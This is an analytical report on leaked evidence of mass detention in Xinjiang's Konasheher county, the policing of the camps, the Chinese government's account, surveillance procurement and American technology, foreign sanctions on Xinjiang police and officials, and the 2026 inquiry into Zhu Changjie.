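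Zenz checked the material against other evidence. The research team matched 4,989 of the 5,074 people in the photographs to names in the spreadsheets. Satellite images show a camp with four four-storey buildings, as the staffing lists describe. A government website confirms the career details of a senior Konasheher officer. Reporters from a group of 13 news organizations made their own checks, and Der Spiegel's team located the Tekes detention centre from a photograph.

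Some of the checks are weaker than they first appear. Of the 209 identity numbers that Zenz matched to outside data, 195 matched files that Zenz had obtained earlier, and only 14 matched other sources, such as government web pages and a facial-recognition company's exposed database. Zenz also concedes that somebody could plant false documents to discredit researchers. But a forger would have had to invent thousands of consistent records and photographs, along with scenes from inside police stations and camps. Zenz reasonably concludes that only the Chinese government could have produced such a collection.

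The spreadsheets cover nearly the whole population of Konasheher, including 184,803 non-Han adults. About 23,000 of these adults were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison in 2017 or 2018. That is 12.7 percent if people are counted as detained on at least one piece of evidence in the files, and 12.3 percent if at least two are required. Konasheher is over 90 percent Uyghur and lies in the south, where the campaign was harshest, so its detention rate cannot be assumed to hold for all of Xinjiang.

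The platform flagged just over 10,000 of the detained adults, or 43 percent, for detention or closer examination. Unless the spreadsheets leave out many flags, more than half of the detainees came to the authorities' attention in some other way.

In one case, the platform flagged a 21-year-old woman on 25 June 2017. Officials left her at home at first because she was breastfeeding, then detained her on 18 August. On 24 December she received a 16-year sentence for disrupting social order and "picking quarrels". The following spring her name was on a re-education camp's list, despite her prison sentence.

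Local officials had little freedom to make exceptions. Nursing mothers in Konasheher could have a year's grace before going to a camp. In 2018 an outside inspection team reprimanded a township Party committee for waiting until eight days after one mother's year ran out to begin investigating her.

### How the police guarded the camps

A brigade of the county police bureau guarded the camps in Konasheher, although the government has called the camps "schools by nature". In 2018 one camp had 54 regular officers, nearly half of them Special Police, and 280 assistant police for 3,722 detainees, or about one guard for every 11. Almost all the assistants were Uyghur, and all six officers in charge were Han. In its 2018 budget, Qira, another southern county, assigned 810 assistant police, 31 percent of its total, to the camps. Many of the assistants hired in the 2016–2017 recruitment drive may therefore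 have become camp guards.

The instructions for the Konasheher camp told officers to handcuff and shackle detainees on trips to hospital. If detainees tried to escape and ignored a warning, officers were to shoot them dead. Chen Quanguo had demanded this in an internal speech in May 2017. In the same speech, he criticized the Kizilsu police for being too soft when they made arrests. In August, the police of Ili prefecture issued a plan that required hoods and shackles for people on their way to detention.

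The camp police were also under surveillance. In 2018 a young Special Police officer from Shaanxi province, who disliked the canteen food, switched off a camp's surveillance system to hide a delivery of Uyghur chicken. This set off an alert at the prefecture's Stability Maintenance Command, which controlled the cameras in all of Kashgar's camps, and he spent three days in confinement.

Testimony from police officers is rare. One retired Han officer, who uses the pseudonym Wang Leizhan, arrived from another province in 2018 with thousands of colleagues. Wang testified in 2021 that the newcomers went straight out to make arrests, and that the camps were run just like criminal detention centres. The files support part of this account, since 13 of the 54 regular officers at the Konasheher camp came from other provinces. Wang's claim that up to 150,000 police were sent to Xinjiang is much harder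 to accept. That number is larger than Zenz and Leibold's estimate of the region's whole police force in 2017, and no other evidence suggests a number nearly as high.

### What the minister knew

Zhao Kezhi, then minister of public security, spoke to officials in Urumqi on 15 June 2018. A transcript of the speech is among the hacked files, and official reports confirm that the event took place. In ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022), Zenz reads it as evidence that China's leader, Xi Jinping, knew of and supported the campaign, and that estimates of one to two million detainees are plausible. ChinaFile's editors did not authenticate the transcript themselves but found Zenz's checks "highly credible".

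In passages that OHCHR quotes, Zhao described Xinjiang's prisons as seriously overcrowded. The central government was supporting 27 prison expansions and one new prison, which would cost 2.27 billion yuan and add 57,300 places by the end of 2018. More people than that had received long sentences in 2017 alone. Zhao also said there were 7,629 convenience police stations, close to the earlier estimate of 7,300.

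The speech is strong evidence that the minister knew how many people the region was locking up and approved of the expansion, but weaker evidence that the ministry ran the detentions. The extra prison staff Zhao mentioned came through the Ministry of Justice, and the construction support came from the national planning commission.

### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government describes the campaign as lawful counter-terrorism. In a 2019 white paper, it stated that since 2014 Xinjiang had broken up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It describes the camps as vocational training that steered minor offenders away from extremism, and says that trainees were free to leave at any time and that all had "graduated" by December 2019. It also says that there have been no terrorist attacks since 2016, and credits its approach with ending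 them.

The official figures do not explain detention on this scale, although the attacks of 2013–2015 were real and any government would have responded to them. The 12,995 terrorists the government says it arrested over about five years equal 15 percent of the number of people who received long sentences in 2017 alone. The claim about attacks is also doubtful, because the fatal stabbing in Pishan took place in February 2017. The government's white paper on the camps undermines the claim that people were free to leave, since it makes entry depend on a decision by the police, the prosecutors or a court. None of the former detainees whom OHCHR interviewed had been able to go home, even for a visit.

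Chinese officials and state media also accuse the foreign researchers of bias. Global Times, a Party newspaper, has accused ASPI of "malicious lies". The Japan Times describes ASPI as "Australia- and U.S.-backed", and Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organization in Washington. These connections are a good reason to check the researchers' findings, but they do not show that the documents are false.

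Much of the evidence does not depend on either of them. The sentencing figures come from Xinjiang's prosecutors, the rules on camps are public, and Human Rights Watch obtained the police app separately. More than a third of OHCHR's interviewees had never given an interview before or had never told their story publicly.

In April 2021 the authorities confirmed part of the exiles' evidence. They said they had checked 12,050 names in the Xinjiang Victims Database, which records missing and detained people. They called 1,342 fabricated but agreed that the other 10,708 people existed. They said 3,244 of these people had criminal convictions, 238 had died and most of the rest were "living a normal life". They published no names or court judgments that would allow families to check these claims.

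The total number of detainees is less certain. Many of the estimates rest on Zenz's work, and OHCHR declined to confirm any of them. It concluded only that the camps had held a "substantial proportion" of the Uyghur and other Muslim minority populations between 2017 and 2019. It could verify only some of the leaked documents, so it did not base any finding on a leaked document alone.

OHCHR published its assessment on 31 August 2022 despite China's firm opposition, which is recorded in The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment of human rights"* (2022). OHCHR found large-scale arbitrary detention and credible allegations of torture, and judged that the detentions "may constitute" crimes against humanity. It made no finding of genocide. Amnesty International had already concluded that crimes against humanity had taken place, as its secretary general repeated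 in *Accountability needed for crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022). Axios itself uses the word "genocide" in *Mapping repression in China's Xinjiang region* (2021).

### After the camps

Some evidence supports the government's statement that it closed the camps. The four-building camp in Konasheher had lost its visible security features by May 2019, and other low-security sites changed in the same way. OHCHR could not confirm that all the camps had closed, and noted that the laws behind them were still in force. Meanwhile, places of formal detention grew. One detention centre near Urumqi expanded from 40 buildings in 2018 to 92 in 2020.

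Much less is known about how the police have chosen whom to detain in 2025 and 2026. The leaked files stop in 2018 or 2019, and OHCHR could find no sentencing statistics for 2020 or later. Many of the prison terms from 2017 have years left to run. The young mother from Konasheher will be in prison until 2033 if she serves her full sentence.

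## What the police bought, and the sanctions and inquiries that followed

The police bought the cameras, servers and software for the campaign from companies, much of it through public tenders. A police bureau that wants a surveillance system posts a notice on a government procurement website, often with a long technical annex, and companies bid. The winner is often a distributor or telecommunications company, which buys the equipment from a manufacturer and installs it. The manufacturer buys chips, some of them American. Foreign sanctions apply to only some of these companies, and what the sanctions can achieve depends largely on which ones.

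### From a tender to a working system

In 2017 the police bureau of Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, invited bids for surveillance equipment and software. ChinaFile later published the feasibility study that the bureau had attached to its call for bids. The bureau wanted 70 new facial-recognition cameras and planned to put 50 of them in mosques, according to The China Project's *China’s invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon* (2020).

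Police all over China were buying similar equipment. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analyzed about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020, found that buyers ranged from the largest cities to small villages, that the systems were poorly coordinated, and that nobody could be sure how well they worked. In Xinjiang the police watched all members of certain ethnic and religious groups, whereas police elsewhere mostly looked for particular kinds of people, such as suspected criminals or dissidents.

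The Shawan notice is evidence of what the bureau intended, but not of whether the cameras were installed or ever identified anyone. No published account appears to follow a Xinjiang police contract from tender to daily use, but records from other places cover the later stages.

In Yutian, a county in Hotan prefecture, a majority-owned subsidiary of the Chinese camera maker Hikvision announced the winning bids for "smart city" projects, according to tender documents. Company records list the subsidiary at the same address as the county police bureau, according to Kharon's *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance*. A supplier's subsidiary was therefore helping to run the purchasing from the customer's own offices. A search of the Yutian tenders that looked only for the police as buyer might miss these projects.

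The clearest evidence that the police used what they bought is a leaked database of regional and Urumqi police records. The Intercept (2021) reported that it contains millions of text messages, call records and contact lists, along with banking records. The police had marked as terrorists former residents who applied for asylum abroad. Some people in re-education seem to have had fixed terms, although the government said that release depended on a trainee's progress.

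### What the procurement records show

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), published on 29 September 2026 by C4ADS, a research group in Washington, covers more recent purchases. It draws on 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. About 134,000 of them are from Xinjiang, including some 21,600 from the Production and Construction Corps, according to a Newsweek article on the study, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng 2026).

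C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", "biometrics" and "big data". It flagged only records that contained at least two of the terms, because one alone, such as "big data", might appear in a tender for school computers. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne 2026), an article in a magazine on religious liberty, reports that C4ADS flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, well under 1 percent of the records, and that 55 of them listed a public security bureau as the buyer.

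Kondi's summary describes public security bureaus as the "primary procurers" of surveillance equipment across the four regions. In Xinjiang this can mean at most that they were the largest single type of buyer, because 85 percent of the flagged contracts list a different buyer. Some of these other buyers may have been acting for the police, as in Yutian, but the totals cannot show how many.

No supplier dominated the Xinjiang contracts. Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology had 14, China Mobile's Xinjiang branch had ten, and CCS Public Information Industry had seven, together about 8 percent of the total. Kondi found that police across the four regions were acquiring biometric systems that use AI and relied mainly on Chinese distributors, especially the three big state telecommunications companies.

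C4ADS acknowledges that the authorities may not publish their most sensitive contracts, and it treats comparisons between regions as indicative only. The main Xinjiang records run from September 2020 to April 2025, so they begin after the building boom of 2016–2018 and nearly a year after the main US export restrictions. They show what the police bought under sanctions but include no earlier purchases for comparison.

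### The part played by US technology

The fullest account of the earlier years is an investigation by the Associated Press (2025). It found that over 25 years American companies had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress and the press.

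IBM's agents in China sold Xinjiang's regional police a program called i2 during the 2010s, according to leaked emails described in Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*. Investigators use i2 to map the links between people, phone calls and payments. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had no knowledge of current abuse and no control over it. The company also referred to what it had contemplated "decades ago", which does not fit well with sales in the same decade as the Strike Hard campaign.

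The investigation began with emails and a database that the freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained. They came from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. According to the agency's account of its methods, reposted by the Canadian privacy group FIPA, Grauer and the agency's reporters checked this material and added procurement records, court judgments and Chinese research papers. The reporters concluded that Landasoft's software was "at the heart" of the mass detentions.

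The emails are good evidence that the Xinjiang police bought American software, but weaker evidence that the detentions depended on it, since the regional data platform had flagged fewer than half of the adults detained in Konasheher county.

Most of the trade was probably legal at the time. For *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver went through thousands of procurement records and found that Chinese police regularly acquired American products. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* explains that they got them at trade exhibitions, from agents and distributors, and sometimes from American companies' own subsidiaries in China. An American manufacturer could therefore supply the Xinjiang police without dealing with them directly.

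### The Entity List rule of October 2019

The United States restricted this trade on 9 October 2019, when the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List. The rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), lists the regional bureau, 18 other police bureaus, Xinjiang Police College and eight companies.

The rule inaccurately describes all 18 bureaus as "subordinate municipal and county" bodies. Fourteen are the bureaus of Xinjiang's prefecture-level units, three belong to cities run by the Production and Construction Corps (Shihezi, Tumxuk and Wujiaqu), and one is the Corps's own police bureau, which is separate from the regional bureau. None is a county bureau, so the rule does not name the police of Shawan or Yutian.

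Anyone supplying one of the 28 listed bodies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules must get a licence, whether that body is the buyer, a go-between or the final user. The rule also applies to dealers outside the United States who resell American goods, and to transfers between companies within China. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of refusal.

A few products can be sold to the police if US officials approve the sale, which they decide case by case. These are mainly equipment for detecting explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, along with protective gear and some medical products. Shipments already on their way to a port on 9 October could still go ahead. A committee drawn from several US departments can add a name to the list by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

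The eight companies are Hikvision and Dahua, which make cameras; SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, known for facial recognition; iFlytek, known for speech recognition; Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers; and Yixin Science and Technology. The US government found that the police were engaging in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance, contrary to US foreign policy interests, and that the companies were enabling these activities.

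The United States also had a practical reason to list suppliers together with their customers. Its export rules usually do not cover a finished Chinese camera with only a small amount of American content. If the list had covered only the police, an American chip maker could still have sold to Hikvision, which could have sold the camera to the police in Kashgar. But the rules do not apply to a camera made entirely from Chinese parts, whoever buys it.

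### The financial sanctions of 2020 and 2021

On 9 July 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned the regional bureau and four officials under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abusers and corrupt officials worldwide. On 22 March 2021, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada announced their own sanctions. The same day, the Treasury also sanctioned Chen Mingguo, who had just become chief of the bureau, and Wang Junzheng, then the Party leader of the Production and Construction Corps.

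| Measure | Police body named | Officials named | What it forbids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Treasury, July 2020 | The regional bureau | Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan, Huo Liujun | Freezes property under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from almost all dealings with those named |
| EU, March 2021 | The Corps' police bureau | Zhu Hailun, Wang Junzheng, Wang Mingshan, Chen Mingguo | Freezes assets, bars anyone in the EU from providing funds or economic resources, and bans the officials from entering |
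| UK, March 2021 | The Corps' police bureau | The same four | Freezes assets, bars the provision of funds or economic resources, and bans the officials from entering |
| Canada, March 2021 | The Corps' police bureau | The same four | Bars Canadians from dealing in their property or supplying goods or financial services, and bans the officials from entering |

The Treasury's measure covers payments and services as well as goods. An American company that wanted to sell the regional bureau a bomb detector would therefore need both an export licence and the Treasury's permission. The State Department also barred Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun and Wang Mingshan from entering the United States.

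In 2021 the European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps but not the regional bureau, which has far more officers. They also left out Chen Quanguo, whom Canada sanctioned in December 2024.

China denied the accusations and called the sanctions interference in its internal affairs. In July 2020 it retaliated by sanctioning several American politicians, including Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz. In March 2021 it banned European, British and Canadian politicians and researchers, among them Adrian Zenz, from entering the country or doing business with it. The European Parliament then froze its approval of an investment agreement with China. China lifted its sanctions on members of the Parliament in April 2025, while the EU kept its sanctions on the Xinjiang officials.

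All the foreign measures against the police were still in force in 2025, but whether each remains so in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The EU's listings lapse unless the member states renew them, which they have usually done each December. The evidence on the companies is more recent. In September 2026, Kondi described the camera makers Hikvision and Uniview as under US sanctions.

### Whether the sanctions changed what the police could buy

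The best evidence that the sanctions had an effect is Hikvision's acknowledgment, reported by Kharon, that the export restrictions had hurt its financial results. A supplier that loses access to American parts has to redesign its products or pay more for substitutes. But lower profits at Hikvision do not show that a police bureau in Xinjiang went without cameras.

American parts also kept appearing in Chinese police equipment. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes a contract from outside Xinjiang, in which Chengmai, a county on the southern island of Hainan, bought a Hikvision system with Uyghur detection as a standard feature, although Hikvision had repeatedly said it had phased out ethnic detection. The system ran on hardware from the American chip maker NVIDIA, nearly four years after the rule. This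 does not prove that NVIDIA broke the rule, since Hikvision could have used old stock or bought from a reseller.

C4ADS (2026) found newer evidence in Xinjiang itself. Its May 2026 study identified American and Taiwanese technology in data-centre documents from 2024 and 2025 connected with China Telecom's Xinjiang branch. Some of the chips were too weak to fall under the general controls on advanced chips, so selling them to a buyer that is not on the Entity List may be legal, even if the data centre serves the police.

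Kondi points out that Hikvision and Uniview remain major suppliers despite US sanctions. This is less significant than it sounds, because the sanctions restrict what those companies can buy from abroad and do not stop them from selling to Chinese police. The US also added Uniview to its Entity List only in December 2024, four months before the Xinjiang records end, so most of the company's contracts in those records probably predate the listing.

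Many other suppliers to Xinjiang's police are not under sanctions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang Security Expo Reflects the Limits of U.S. Sanctions* reports that several exhibitors at a security fair in Xinjiang held approvals to sell their products in the United States, Canada, the EU, Japan and elsewhere. It argues that the sanctions on officials and police bureaus overlooked the companies behind the security system. That criticism is fair for the smaller suppliers, but the 2019 rule covered eight large ones.

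The measures have probably raised costs for the large manufacturers without stopping the police from buying what they wanted. They came only after Xinjiang had built most of its police stations and camps, and by then China had a large surveillance industry of its own. Kondi recommends more pressure on distributors and final users. C4ADS recommends adding China Telecom to the Entity List and requiring checks on where sensitive exports end up. These steps could reduce the supply of American servers and chips, but they would do little to stop Chinese distributors from selling Chinese cameras to county police bureaus.

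### The inquiry into Zhu Changjie

On 20 June 2026 China's Communist Party disciplinary commission and state anti-corruption agency announced an investigation into Zhu Changjie, who led the bureau from 2009 to 2017. Xinhua's *Former senior official of Xinjiang under probe* (2026) describes the allegation as "suspected severe violations of Party discipline and the law". Li noted that the announcement gave no further details. Chinese anti-corruption bodies use this wording for almost every senior official they investigate, so it does not indicate what Zhu may have done.

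The leaders of Xinjiang's Party committee met the next day under Chen Xiaojiang, the region's current Party secretary. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix News (2026), they declared their support for the inquiry and called for loyalty to the Party leadership and "zero tolerance" of corruption. The reported statement did not mention detentions, surveillance or the conduct of the police. As of early December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have announced any charges or other outcome.

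No public information connects the case with the security campaign. Zhu headed the bureau when the Strike Hard campaign began and when the first convenience police stations opened, but left about two months before the police began sending people to the camps on a large scale. Zhu also held other senior posts in Xinjiang, the last until 2018, so the alleged offences may be unrelated to the police. The US, EU, British and Canadian sanctions of 2020 and 2021 did not name Zhu.
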